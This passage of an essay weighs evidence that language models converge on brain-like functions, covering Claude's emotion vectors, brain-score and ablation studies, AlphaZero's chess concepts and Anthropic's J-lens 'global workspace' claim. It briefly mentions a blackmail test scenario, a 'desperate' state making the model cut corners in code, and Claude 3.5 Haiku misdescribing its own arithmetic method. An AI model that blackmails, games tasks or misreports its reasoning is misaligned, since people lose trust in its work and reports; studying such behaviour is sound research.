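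These results rule out mere copying. They also show more than the modelling of other people's emotions, since the "desperate" vector changed how the model wrote code. The blackmail scenario is harder to interpret because Alex is also a character. The vector was active both when the model read desperate emails from other people and when it wrote Alex's reply. Anthropic compares the model to a method actor, whose idea of what a character feels affects the performance. If the model is always playing a character, there may be little difference between modelling an emotion and using it.

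The likeness to human emotion has limits. Anthropic found that the vectors mostly encode whatever emotion is relevant to the current or upcoming text, and do not keep a lasting record of Claude's state. A person who has had a fright is usually still on edge minutes later. The evidence does not show that Claude has the function of fear if that function includes such persistence, but it is much stronger if fear only has to respond to danger and make behaviour more cautious. Anthropic also states that the model need not use mechanisms like the brain's, and that none of the findings show whether it feels anything.

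On premise 5, Anthropic's own explanation is that the model inherited the vectors from pretraining. Post-training changed when they became active, making states such as "gloomy" and "reflective" more common and "enthusiastic" less common.

The neuroscientist Nicole Rust accepts the functional reading in The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about ‘emotions’?*. She compares "emotion" to "memory", a word we apply to laptops without assuming they experience anything. She also argues that the vectors help Claude solve problems. For example, when Claude had used much of its token budget, the "desperate" vector became active and the model planned to work more efficiently. Rust infers that something like emotion can exist without feelings, because there is no evidence that Claude has any. That inference is too quick, since a lack of evidence for feelings is not evidence that Claude lacks them.

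Rust hopes that studying such states will help explain what emotions do for people. *how emotions affect llms*, from Luo Lab, a neuroscience laboratory at Stanford, calls it debatable whether emotional computations in a language model can teach us about those in brains. The model's learning from human writing is a reason to share this doubt. If Claude cuts corners when "desperate" because desperate people in its training text did so, the experiment shows how people behave, or how they write about behavior, but not why desperation evolved. It could still show how such a state affects planning once a system has it, which is difficult to test in people.

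### Comparing language models with brains

Researchers have also compared language models with brains directly, using the methods developed for vision. In 2021, Martin Schrimpf and colleagues tested 43 language models on brain recordings from people reading or hearing sentences. Models that predicted the next word more accurately also predicted brain responses more accurately, and the best accounted for nearly all the explainable variation in some recordings. Many researchers took this as a sign that the brain's language system also works by predicting words.

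Later work cast doubt on both the scores and their interpretation. In 2024, Richard Antonello and Alexander Huth showed that the layers of a language model that best predict upcoming words are not the ones that best predict brain activity. They suggested that language models match brains because the models capture many features of language, whatever the brain uses those features for. In the same year, Ebrahim Feghhi, Nima Hadidi and colleagues examined how researchers had divided brain recordings into data for fitting and data for testing. Brain activity changes slowly, so a random division can put similar activity, recorded seconds apart, in both sets. With such a division, a trivial model that encoded only closeness in time outperformed the language models.

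Even a sound match between a language model and the brain's language network would be little evidence that they developed independently. The model learned from text written by people with such networks, and it may well carry traces of how those networks organise language.

A more demanding test is to remove the parts of a model that most resemble the brain. Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026), in *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?*, did this with 17 models of 3 to 72 billion parameters. They studied *attention heads*, the components that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. Each head divides its attention among those tokens in shares that add up to 1.

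The task was to complete a sequence such as AAABAAA, where the answer is B. People saw icons, while the models received words or symbols. Electrodes on the scalp recorded people's brain activity (EEG) each time their eyes settled on an item. Averaging the signals from the front of the head gave one waveform for each of eight patterns, and hence 28 distances between pairs of patterns. The researchers scored every head in three ways:

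- Its *brain score* measured how well the distances between its outputs matched those 28 distances.
- Its *patching score* measured how much it helped with the answer. The researchers scrambled the pattern in a prompt, inserted the head's output from an intact prompt, and recorded how far the probability of the correct answer rose.
- Its *concept score* measured whether it represented the abstract pattern in the same way for English words, German words and symbols.

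Brain scores and patching scores were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of 0.017. The researchers then removed heads in order of each score and compared the damage with that from removing the same number at random. They did the same for two types of head that were common among the most brain-like ones, which they named after what the heads attend to:

| Heads removed first | Largest average loss of accuracy beyond random removal | Share of heads removed at that point |
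|---|---|---|
| Highest patching scores | 42.6 points | 12.5% |
| Highest concept scores | 20.7 points | 19.5% |
| Highest brain scores | 12.8 points | 24.5% |
| Attend to repeated items | 11.2 points | 15.5% |
| Attend to the odd one out | No more than 0.3 points | Any |

Removing the brain-like heads did more harm than random removal in 15 of the 17 models, so they did contribute something. The odd-one-out heads attended to the items that people looked at most in every model, yet removing them usually did less harm than removing random heads. In Llama-3.1-70B, removing 800 of them, or 16% of all its heads, lowered accuracy only from 71.5% to 63.5%, whereas random removal typically lowered it to below 50%.

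Pinier and colleagues suggest that this kind of attention may be a spandrel, or by-product, because a head has to attend to something even when later layers make little use of its output. The researchers also can't tell whether people looked at the odd item because it was odd or because it was the answer, since the odd item was the answer in five of the eight patterns.

The study used a single EEG signal, which may reflect looking as much as reasoning, and different recordings might pick out different heads. Other heads may also have compensated for the ones removed. Pinier and colleagues note that two earlier studies found closer links between resemblance and performance. In one, units that responded selectively to language were more brain-like than random units and were important to the model. In the other, models trained to make poor predictions of brain activity became worse at language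 tasks. The lesson for premise 2 is that a brain score can't replace an ablation.

### Separate neurons for separate kinds of reasoning

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) makes a stronger case for convergence. In people, largely separate brain networks handle language, formal reasoning such as arithmetic and logic, reasoning about the physical world, and reasoning about other minds. The study used ablation to test whether six models of 24 to 123 billion parameters have a similar division.

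They assembled 46 tasks, each made up of pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. For every neuron, they estimated its importance as

attribution = (activity on the original − activity on the alternative) × slope

where the slope measures how strongly the model's preference for the correct answer depends on that neuron. A neuron scores highly if it distinguishes the two problems and the answer depends on it. Han and colleagues then took the top 0.1% of neurons for each task.

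Tasks from the same domain shared 12.9% of these neurons on average, and tasks from different domains shared 3.0%. An automatic grouping of the tasks by shared neurons largely recovered the four domains. To test whether the neurons mattered, the researchers replaced their activity during one task with activity from the alternative version of the problem, then measured the effect on other tasks:

| Neurons disrupted | Loss of accuracy on other tasks in the same domain | Loss of accuracy in other domains |
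|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 points | Under 0.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

Disrupting the language neurons damaged the models' grammar, but they still reasoned fairly well. When the physical-reasoning neurons were disrupted instead, the models reached wrong conclusions but expressed them in good grammar. Neurologists see a similar pattern in patients whose brain damage affects one ability and spares another.

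Han and colleagues argue that the division is a general principle of intelligent systems. They propose that it prevents interference. If the same neurons handled arithmetic and social reasoning, learning one could damage the other, and doing both at once could mix them up. One theory holds that brains specialise to save energy, but the models specialised without that pressure.

Premise 5 is stronger here than it was for emotions. Text describes how angry people behave, but it doesn't specify which neurons a network should use for physics and which for grammar. The text might still encourage the division indirectly, because people write about mathematics and about their friends in different places and with different words, and code shares much of its notation with mathematics. Han and colleagues checked that similar wording in the prompts did not explain the overlap. They also found that GPT-2,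 a much weaker model from 2019, separated language from everything else but not the three kinds of reasoning from each other. These checks make a simple effect of vocabulary unlikely, but they don't rule out an effect of how the training text divides its subjects. GPT-2 also differs from the newer models in size and training data, not only in ability.

The likeness to brains is also coarser than a reader might infer from the numbers. Han and colleagues recorded no brain activity, and they acknowledge that many of the 46 tasks have not been tested on the brain networks they assigned them to. Premise 3 also has a gap, because if these abilities became separate in brains mainly because that saved energy, and in the models because it reduced interference, the similar arrangements are solutions to different problems.

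### Chess concepts without human games

The clearest way to satisfy premise 5 is to leave human examples out of training. DeepMind's AlphaZero started with random weights and the rules of chess, and learned by playing against itself. It saw no human games and became far stronger than any human player.

*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) describes a search for human chess concepts inside AlphaZero's network. The researchers used *probing*, which fits a simple formula to a layer's activity and tests whether it can predict a chosen quantity, such as which side has the stronger pieces. Once the network had trained, simple formulas could predict many human chess concepts accurately. Many of these concepts became predictable around the point in training when AlphaZero's knowledge of openings developed rapidly.

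AlphaZero can't have inherited the concepts from human games, so the shared problem is the obvious explanation. AlphaZero and human players follow the same rules, so their problems match unusually closely. The evidence for premise 2 is less complete, because a probe can detect information that the network never uses, and researchers who probe for human concepts won't find other kinds.

A follow-up, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023, journal version 2025), searched AlphaZero's activity for concepts that people did not already have, without specifying them in advance. The researchers kept a concept only if they could teach it to another AI system and if it was characteristic of AlphaZero's games rather than human ones. They then showed example positions to four leading grandmasters, all of whom chose better moves afterwards than at the start. Four players is a small sample, and without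 a comparison group, practice may account for some of the gain. But the results suggest that AlphaZero's concepts overlap only partly with those of human players, even though both play the same game.

AlphaZero is therefore good evidence that a problem can lead a network to concepts that people also have, but not that the network reinvented an evolved function. Chess players worked out the concept of a weak pawn structure over centuries and passed it on through books and teaching. Natural selection didn't give it to them, so premise 1 is false in this case. AlphaZero satisfies premise 5 and Claude's emotion vectors do not, but people's emotions are much more likely than their chess concepts to be products of evolution.

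### Evolved animals and imitations of documents

In an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, said that developers are building "ghosts" rather than animals, because language models come from imitating what people have put on the internet and not from evolution. Simon Willison quotes him as "very hesitant" to take inspiration from brains for this reason. In an earlier blog post, excerpted in lnebres's *speaking with ghosts*, Karpathy called the models "a kind of statistical distillation of humanity's documents". He also thinks that developers could make them more like animals over time.

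As Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, Karpathy argues that evolution supplies much of an animal's intelligence before the animal learns anything, whereas language models get their starting point from human writing. This contrast explains the findings about emotion well. It also explains why a system with no body and no predators has a state resembling fear at all, which an argument from shared problems would not predict.

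The best reply is that imitation determines what a model has to produce but not how it produces it. The documents contain the results of human thinking, and gradient descent has to find an internal organisation that can generate those results. If that organisation resembles the brain's in ways the documents don't reveal, then part of the likeness was reinvented. The separation of reasoning domains may be an example. Karpathy could accept this and still be right about emotions. His contrast is more useful when applied to each function separately than to the whole system.

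Post-training also rewards models for answers that a program can verify, and the successful method need not appear in any human text. But this training starts from a model already trained on many human solutions, whereas AlphaZero started from random weights. A function that appeared only at this stage would be more likely to have developed independently of human writing than one already present after pretraining. Training a model from scratch on text stripped of words for mental states would test this more directly.

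## The claim that language models developed a global workspace

In July 2026, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They reported that Claude had developed something like the arrangement that makes information conscious in people, according to one leading theory. Anthropic describes such a workspace as "a general solution that intelligent systems arrive at", which is a claim of convergence. There is now enough evidence for and against this claim to check it against all five premises.

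### Global workspace theory

Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory in 1988. He pictured the brain as a collection of specialised processors for vision, language, movement and so on, which work in parallel and mostly without our awareness. In his theory, we become conscious of something when it enters a small shared workspace that broadcasts it to all the processors. A person walking down the street keeps her balance without thinking about it, but if she steps on a nail, she can describe it, remember it and decide to sit down.

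Stanislas Dehaene, Jean-Pierre Changeux and Lionel Naccache later proposed how neurons could do this. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a set of commentaries that Anthropic invited, Dehaene and Naccache describe the workspace as a network of neurons with long-range connections, densest in the prefrontal, parietal and high-level temporal cortex. The network amplifies one piece of information, keeps it active and shares it.

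Information enters the workspace suddenly, in a process called *ignition*. A very faint image causes a brief, local response. A slightly stronger one causes a sustained response across much of the cortex after about a quarter of a second. An image at the threshold can do either, so repeated trials produce two clusters of responses with little in between. The workspace can also hold only a little at once, which is why people absorbed in one task can fail to see someone in a gorilla suit.

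Dehaene and Naccache think the workspace evolved to let the processors share information and work together on new tasks. Linking 20 processors directly to one another would take 20 × 19 = 380 one-way connections, but linking each to and from a shared workspace would take only 40.

Global workspace theory is about *access*, meaning that information is available for report, reasoning and the control of action. The convergence argument depends only on access in this sense.

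### The Jacobian lens

People can usually put their conscious thoughts into words, so Gurnee and colleagues looked for activity in Claude that could influence what Claude might say, whether or not it was about to say it. Their method, the *Jacobian lens* or J-lens, works on the residual stream, the running total that every layer of a transformer reads and adds to.

Let h_ℓ,t be the list of numbers in the stream at layer ℓ and token position t. A Jacobian is a table of slopes. Here it records how much each number in the final layer, at the same position or a later one, t′, would change if each number in h_ℓ,t changed slightly. The lens averages these tables over many prompts and positions:

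J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, for t′ ≥ t

The model scores each word w in its vocabulary by applying a fixed list of weights, u_w, to the final layer. Carrying those weights back through the average table gives a direction for the word at layer ℓ:

v_w = J_ℓᵀ u_w

On average, a small push in this direction does more than any other push of the same size to make the model say w, now or later. An invented example shows why the averaging matters:

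| Small push at a middle layer | Change in score for "spider", prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction A | +2 | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| Direction B | +6 | −3 | −3 | 0 |

Direction B has the largest effect in any one prompt, but its effects average to zero across prompts. The lens keeps direction A, which favours "spider" in every context.

An older method, the *logit lens*, applies the final weights directly to a middle layer without using the table. Louapre (2026) compared the two methods in *J-Space*, using a small Google model that was completing a sentence about the animal that spins webs. The J-lens first showed "spiders" at layer 21 of 34, while the logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26.

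A vocabulary has more words than the stream has numbers, so a mixture of enough word directions can reproduce almost any activity. Gurnee and colleagues therefore limited the *J-space* to patterns that a few word directions, usually no more than 25, can produce when added together with positive weights. They estimated how many directions were active by adding them until the next one improved the match to the activity less than a random direction would. In the middle layers, the typical number was about 25.

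These active directions accounted for no more than about 10% of the variation in the model's activity. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) proves that a direction favoured by this kind of averaging may account for any share of the variation. The low figure is therefore a finding about the model, though it is less surprising given that the J-space allows only a few directions in a stream of several thousand numbers.

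### Changing the contents of the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether Claude uses these patterns by swapping one word's pattern for another's and leaving the rest of the activity alone. Most of the tests were on Claude Sonnet 4.5:

| Task | Swap | Original output | Output after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silently choose a sport, then name it | Soccer → rugby | Soccer | Rugby |
| Give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs | Spider → ant | 8 | 6 |
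| Write a line to rhyme with "night" | Fight → light | "coming fight" | "morning light" |
| Name the capital of France | France → China | Paris | Beijing |
| Name a famous author in the language of a Spanish passage | Spanish → French | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the same passage | Spanish → French | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |

The swap from France to China also changed Claude's answers about the country's language and continent. This suggests that several processes use one shared representation of the country, since changing a copy used by only one of them would have affected only one answer. But the method is less reliable than these examples suggest. Louapre reports that swaps of ordinary strength gave the appropriate new answer in 76 of 192 trials, or 40%. Doubling the strength raised this to 101, or 53%.

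Claude could also change the contents of its J-space on request. The researchers told it to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, and "orange" became active although the sentence didn't mention fruit. When they asked it to work out 3² − 2 while copying, "nine" appeared and then, in later layers, "seven". When they told Claude not to think about something, the concept was less active than when they told it to think about it, but much more active than when they never mentioned it. Anthropic compares this to people who try not to think of a white bear. The resemblance may be shallow, because an instruction that names a concept is likely to activate it in any system that reads the instruction.

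To find out what Claude can do without its J-space, the researchers removed the J-space's most active contents at every point in a text. Claude still wrote fluently, classified sentiment, answered multiple-choice questions and found facts in passages about as well as before. But its performance on multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero, and it did worse at writing summaries and rhyming poems than a much smaller intact model. Stronger ablations, or ablations in later layers, could also make its text incoherent, so the separation between the two groups of abilities was not complete.

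Whether some information appears in the J-space depends on the task. A language model has to track how many characters are in a line to predict where the line will break. Dehaene and Naccache point out that this count normally stays outside Claude's J-space but appears there when a task explicitly requires it. They compare this to how people can turn their attention to something they usually do automatically.

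### Comparison with the human workspace

Dehaene and Naccache consider the J-space a landmark finding. They suggest that a global workspace may be a "universal computational solution" on which brains and machines converge when they have to chain steps of reasoning, reuse intermediate results and report on their own processing. They and Anthropic also describe several differences:

| | Human workspace, on the neuronal theory | J-space in Claude |
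|---|---|---|
| Entry | All-or-none | Commits abruptly to one reading of ambiguous text, but a threshold for entry remains to be shown |
| What keeps information available | Signals that circulate in recurrent loops | One pass through the layers, plus attention to earlier tokens |
| Capacity | One item at a time, or three or four in working memory | About 25 words, which may express around six ideas |
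| Physical basis | Probably specialised neurons with long connections | Directions spread over ordinary units |
| Content | Images, sounds, movements and words | Almost entirely words |

The absence of loops matters more than the lack of dedicated cells, because it affects the function itself and not just the machinery. A person can hold a thought for several seconds without new input, whereas a single pass through Claude's layers has a fixed length. However, Claude can look up stored activity from far back in a text, long after human working memory would have faded.

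Dehaene and Naccache proposed adapting tests that psychologists already use on people. One is *trace conditioning*, in which an animal learns that one event predicts another that comes after a gap. According to their theory, bridging a gap of a second or two requires conscious access, but learning about events that overlap does not. The version for Claude uses lists in which the first word determines the last, with varying numbers of distracting words between them. In preliminary results, removing the J-space made Claude worse at completing lists with longer gaps, but not at completing lists in which the first and last words were adjacent.

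Another test requires a person to hold back an obvious answer. Claude read about croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, then had to name either the country or a different one. When the researchers removed "France" from the early J-space (layers 9 to 13), Claude could still name France when asked to, but it failed about five times as often when told to avoid it. Claude apparently needed the representation to suppress the answer, much as people need their prefrontal cortex to override a habit.

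These matches are impressive because the tests came from the theory before anyone had run them on Claude. But both are loose analogies. In the conditioning experiments, an animal learns the connection over many trials, and a gap of ten words is not obviously like a gap of two seconds.

### A privileged set, a stream or a workspace

Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study whether AI systems could be conscious or have moral status, separate three claims that the word "workspace" can run together. In their commentary, Butlin and colleagues define them as follows:

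- **Privileged set.** Some of the model's representations are available for report, control and flexible reasoning.
- **Privileged stream.** Those representations also belong together, because common mechanisms control what enters and how it affects the rest of the model.
- **Global workspace.** The stream also has a limited capacity, connects specialised modules, broadcasts to all of them, and helps select what enters next.

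They find the evidence for a privileged set strong. They also see signs of a stream, such as earlier contents of the J-space shaping later ones. When Claude Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, for instance, 21, 42 and 49 appeared in that order. But the representations for arithmetic and those for writing poetry might each be accessible through separate mechanisms, in which case they wouldn't form a single stream. Gurnee and colleagues also acknowledge that they don't know what determines which information enters the J-space.

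The capacity figure illustrates the difficulty. The lens has one direction for each token, so it may count "dog", "Dog" and the French "chien" separately, and miss any concept that takes several tokens to write. The number of active words could therefore be well above or below the number of concepts in Claude's workspace, if it has one.

The full theory requires self-contained modules, and the paper offers no evidence that the rest of Claude consists of them. Han and colleagues found separate neurons for different kinds of reasoning. These may be a counterpart, but specialised neurons need not form modules that work independently. Without modules, it is unclear what "broadcasting to all of them" would mean. Butlin and colleagues add that this picture may be idealised even for the human brain.

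### Replication in another model

Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind, and two junior researchers repeated parts of the study on Qwen 3.6 27B. Nanda is convinced that models have a kind of working memory for intermediate results and that the J-lens gives an approximate view of it. He takes no firm position on whether this memory resembles a global workspace.

The results in Qwen were mixed:

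| Experiment | Result in Qwen |
|---|---|
| Swapping a concept before Claude's equivalent of "name it" | Weak effect in the expected direction |
| Bringing a concept to mind on request | Moderate success |
| Intermediate steps in translation and in recognising typing errors | Replicated |
| Facts that take two steps, such as a country and then its capital | Swapping the final answer worked better than swapping the intermediate step |
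| Planning rhymes, and arithmetic | Did not replicate |

Nanda thinks the failures may be due to mistakes in the replication or to Qwen being a weaker model. The result for two-step facts has another possible explanation. Qwen may represent Paris roughly as "Frenchness" plus "capital city". If so, it could answer a question about the capital of the country that makes champagne by adding the two, without first identifying France. Swapping France for China would then change "Frenchness" to "Chineseness" and lead to Beijing, even though Qwen never reasoned from country to capital.

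This explanation is less likely in Claude. Gurnee and colleagues found that, in the middle layers, swapping the intermediate step changed the answer more than swapping the answer itself did. If both swaps worked only by changing a general Frenchness, they should have been about equally effective. Nanda also finds the rhyming example hard to explain more simply, because changing the planned word altered an earlier word in the line.

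### Does the method guarantee the result?

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel makes a more basic objection in The Intrinsic Perspective's *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall*. The J-lens finds activity that influences what a model will say, so according to Hoel it is no surprise that this activity is reportable, or that it has the other properties that go with reportability. A theory that equates conscious access with reportability could hardly fail a test that measures reportability.

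This is a good objection to some of the findings, but it doesn't apply equally to all of them:

| Finding | Does the method guarantee it? |
|---|---|
| Replacing "soccer" with "rugby" makes Claude say "rugby" | Largely, because the lens selects directions that promote their own word |
| Many parts of the network read from and write to the J-space | Partly, because averaging favours directions with large and consistent effects |
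| Replacing "spider" with "ant" changes 8 to 6 | No, because the lens selects the "ant" direction for promoting "ant", not "6" |
| The same swap of countries changes several different answers correctly | No, because each answer depends on a different fact |
| Claude keeps writing Spanish after the swap to French | No, because the lens was not selected for sparing automatic tasks |
| Removing the J-space damages reasoning more than fluency | No, and one might have expected removing likely words to damage fluency most |

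Hoel anticipates part of this reply by asking how reportability could fail to involve internal reasoning. But a model's report can differ from its reasoning, as when Claude 3.5 Haiku said it had added by carrying the 1 but had used a different method. A model could in principle use one set of representations to work something out and another to talk about it. The swaps suggest that, at least for some tasks, Claude uses the same ones for both.

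Hoel's case against the boundaries of the supposed workspace is stronger. Gurnee and colleagues divide Claude's layers into an early "sensory" stage, a workspace in the middle and a late "motor" stage that prepares the next token. They admit that they drew the boundary between the workspace and the motor stage somewhat post hoc. Hoel argues that without this boundary, the workspace would be little more than a gradual approach to the output. He also cites an early analysis of open models that showed no sharp division into three stages. Nanda's replication fits this, since the middle of Qwen looked more like two or three overlapping bands.

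The boundary with the early stage is uncertain for another reason. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) shows that the J-lens approximates the best linear prediction of the final layer's average future state. In Qwen3-8B, the approximation is worst in early layers, where many nonlinear steps remain. The lens could therefore fail to find readable words in those layers even if the workspace had already begun.

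The three-stage picture is thus much weaker evidence than the swaps. Hoel adds that the logit lens, an even more direct measure of what the model is about to say, recovers much of the same structure. This would damage the case for a workspace if the structure were the main evidence, but finding the same intermediate results with two imperfect methods doesn't make those results any less useful to the model.

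### Testing for ignition

All-or-none entry is one of the theory's most distinctive predictions, and researchers have begun to look for it in language models. Rahbar (2026), in *The Ignition Index*, trained simple classifiers to read linguistic information, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, from each layer of 12 models. He fitted their accuracy with an S-shaped curve:

accuracy(ℓ) = low + (high − low) / (1 + e^(−β(ℓ − ℓ₀)))

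Here ℓ₀ is the layer in the middle of the rise, and a larger β means a steeper rise. The average β was 130 for standard transformers and 69 for Mamba, a design without attention. Rahbar interprets the difference as a sign that attention acts like a global broadcast.

The evidence is weaker than the difference suggests. Rahbar gives the width of the rise as 4.39/β layers, so both averages imply a rise narrower than a tenth of a layer, but he measured accuracy only once per layer. Nearly a quarter of the fits also hit the maximum value he allowed. Contrary to two of the theory's predictions, β did not consistently increase with model size or input clarity. Ignition is also supposed to be a sudden change as a stimulus gets stronger, whereas β measures how suddenly accuracy changes from one layer to the next. The study doesn't examine entry into the J-space.

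Dehaene and Naccache propose a test closer to the theory, in which researchers would present a stimulus at the threshold and see whether the J-space responses fall into two clusters. *A Cross-Entropy Audit (CEA) for Consciousness Tests* (van Rooyen, 2026) shows how this could go wrong. A brain responds differently to the same faint sound on different trials, but a language model with fixed weights produces the same activity whenever it reads the same text. Researchers therefore have to vary the text, for instance by using clues to many different concepts.

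Suppose a model's response to every concept rises gradually as the model reads more clues. Half the concepts need about two clues to produce a strong response, and the other half need about six. With four clues, the first half will produce strong responses and the rest weak ones, so the results will form two clusters even without ignition.

van Rooyen simulated 12,000 sets of responses that rose gradually, and analysed them with statistical models from a test that researchers had used on people. The test wrongly found two states in 989 of them. In the setting where concepts differed most in how much evidence they needed, it did so in 651 of 1,000. A version adapted to language models made no such errors and detected 599 of 600 simulated cases that really had two states. Its estimates of uncertainty were still too narrow in half of the gradual settings, however, and van Rooyen has not yet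 reported confirmatory results from a real language model. Ignition in Claude therefore remains an open question.

### Does the rest of the model use what it receives?

Ablation cannot fully test the workspace claim, because a network can depend on a workspace without using it as the theory requires, as He and Wu showed in *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (November 2026). Suppose one module tracks who is holding each object, another tracks where each person is, and a user asks where the football is. The first module might send the holder's name, which the second uses to look up the location. Or the first might have obtained the location some other way and send that, leaving the second only to pass it on. Blocking the channel between them causes a wrong answer in both cases.

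He and Wu tell them apart by taking a message from one story and inserting it into another:

| | Who has the football | Where Jeff is | Where Bill is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story the network is reading | Jeff | Room | Hospital |
| Story the message comes from | Bill | Not needed | Kitchen |

If the second module does not use the message, it will output "room". If it passes on a finished answer, it will output "kitchen". If it combines the name "Bill" with its own information, it will output "hospital", which is correct in neither story.

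Small networks whose modules could communicate only through a workspace gave the combined answer in 97% of cases. But of two other networks that differed only in their training data, one passed on finished answers while the other combined information, even though accuracy, ablation and an ordinary swap gave the same results for both. A network with another design answered every question while hardly using its workspace.

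He and Wu name the representations found in large language models as the next target for this test. The swap of countries in Claude already resembles it. Claude would answer "Paris" if it ignored the change, and "China" if it only passed on the new content. To answer "Beijing", it has to combine the new country with a fact stored elsewhere, unless the general "Chineseness" that Nanda describes is enough. The swaps are therefore better evidence of genuine use than ablation alone would be, but they worked about half the time at best.

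### Judging the five premises

*Premise 1, that animals have a workspace because it solved a problem for them,* is plausible but has little direct support. Dehaene and Naccache cite considerable evidence that brains respond suddenly and widely to consciously perceived stimuli, but this is evidence about how brains work today. Nobody has the kind of evidence that selection favored a workspace that exists for chickadees' spatial memory, and the workspace may have begun as a by-product of a large, densely connected cortex.

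*Premise 2, that Claude has the function too,* depends on how detailed the description of the function is. If "workspace" just means a privileged set of representations that a system can report and use for flexible reasoning, the premise is very probably true. If the workspace also has to connect separate modules and admit information by ignition, the evidence is insufficient. Researchers also can't check whether the same swaps have the same effect in people, an experiment that Dehaene and Naccache describe as still a dream for neuroscientists.

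*Premise 3, that a similar problem explains the likeness,* has a good argument in its favour. When a model processes the name "Michael Jordan", it retrieves facts such as basketball and Chicago before it is clear which the text will require. Nanda argues that because many later processes may need the same fact, it helps to store each fact in a consistent form that they can all use. The ablation results are consistent with this, since the J-space matters most for tasks with several steps.

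In the theory, however, the brain's problem is slightly different. Dehaene and Naccache say the human workspace evolved to connect processors that would otherwise be isolated, and Claude's processors may not be isolated. The two problems match if we describe both as making intermediate results available for unforeseen uses, but then Premise 1 must also be about that broader problem.

*Premise 4, that the designers did not put it in,* is partly true. Nobody specified which information should enter the J-space or gave Claude a component for silent reasoning. But engineers did build the residual stream, which every layer can use, and the attention that carries information between tokens. Any transformer therefore has many of the parts needed for broadcasting before training begins. Training better explains why only some information enters the J-space, because nothing in the architecture requires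 arithmetic steps to enter it and the count of characters in a line to stay out.

*Premise 5, that Claude did not learn the function from the products of minds that already have it,* is the weakest. The J-space is already present after pretraining on human writing, and people largely write what they have conscious access to. A written argument includes the steps its author could report, but not how she kept her balance or recognised each letter. Training on millions of such arguments would favour separating reportable steps from everything else, whether or not that separation is a general solution.

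Even so, some of the structure may not depend on text. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) calculated word directions for 23 language models from five families. In late layers, different families arranged the words similarly, with an average score of 0.78 on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (matching). The models' final word weights alone scored 0.64, so the layers added to a similarity already present in those weights.

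Murphy and Brostow then examined 19 image classifiers that had never processed text. They used only the names of other objects to find a rotation from a language model's directions to a classifier's, then applied it to the language model's direction for the object being tested. Adding the rotated direction made the classifier favour the right object over almost all others. The arrangement of concepts therefore doesn't come from text alone, although people chose the photographs and their categories. But this is not evidence that image classifiers have a workspace. Any classifier has directions that promote its possible answers, and Murphy and Brostow did not test whether these classifiers use them for report, control or multi-step reasoning.

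## When human words for machines mislead

Hoel's complaint about the workspace was that Anthropic's method made the name fit in advance. Critics often make a more general complaint, that researchers anthropomorphise machines. This can mean any of three things:

- **A psychological tendency.** People readily see minds in things that have none.
- **A choice of vocabulary.** Researchers describe machines in words made for people, such as "attention" or "fear".
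- **A faulty inference.** Someone concludes that a machine has a human trait when the evidence supports less than that.

Anthropomorphism counts against a claim only when it involves a faulty inference. For example, one team found a unit in its simulated fish and called it wariness. The team may have been inclined to see wariness everywhere, and the word comes from animals, but the unit might still keep the fish hidden as wariness does. It would be a mistake to conclude that the fish also dreads the pike, because nobody tested that.

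### From tendency and wording to bad inferences

In the 1960s, people attributed understanding and empathy to ELIZA, a chatbot that only matched patterns in what they typed. In *The Embodied Hijack*, Macrine (2026) argues that such reactions persist even in people who know that a system has no inner life. She hypothesizes that our brains treat fluent, responsive conversation as a sign of a living body because, throughout our evolution, only living bodies produced it.

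People's tendency to see minds in machines makes their impressions weak evidence of a mind, but not evidence against one. Suppose people see a mind in 95% of the systems that have one and in 80% of those that don't. Their impression then multiplies the odds of a mind by 0.95 / 0.80, or about 1.2. A critic who points out the tendency has shown that the impression is nearly worthless, so the claim that a system has a mind needs other evidence.

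Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, measured the vocabulary. Their method hides a phrase such as "the model" in a sentence and asks a small language model which pronouns would fit the gap:

score = log (probability of "he", "she" and so on / probability of "it" and so on)

If human pronouns get 6% and non-human ones 3%, the score is log 2, and the sentence counts as anthropomorphic because the score is above zero. Among computer science abstracts that mention a system, network or model, the share with at least one such sentence rose from 34% in January 2023 to 40% in December 2024. For abstracts about large language models, the share reached 48%. In a separate collection of papers on language processing, interpretability was among the topics with the highest rates.

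The score doesn't distinguish mistaken descriptions from correct ones, so these figures are not an error rate. Ibrahim and Cheng worry more about assumptions than about words. One assumption is that a model should reason in written language because people can follow it, but some researchers have had models reason by feeding their internal activity back into them without turning it into words. Replacing the human words would leave that assumption in place. Ibrahim and Cheng don't want to abolish human analogies, which they acknowledge have led to real advances.

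Describing a machine in human words is more likely to lead to a faulty inference when people already tend to see a mind in it. A word like "fear" has many implications, and a researcher with evidence for one may assume the others. A reader already inclined to see a mind in the system is unlikely to object.

### Wishful naming

In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976), the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained about programmers who named parts of their programs after what they hoped those parts would do. According to a passage reproduced in *wishful mnemonics* (2023), a researcher who calls the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND is "merely begging the question". McDermott advised calling it G0034 and seeing whether anyone still believed that it implemented some part of understanding.

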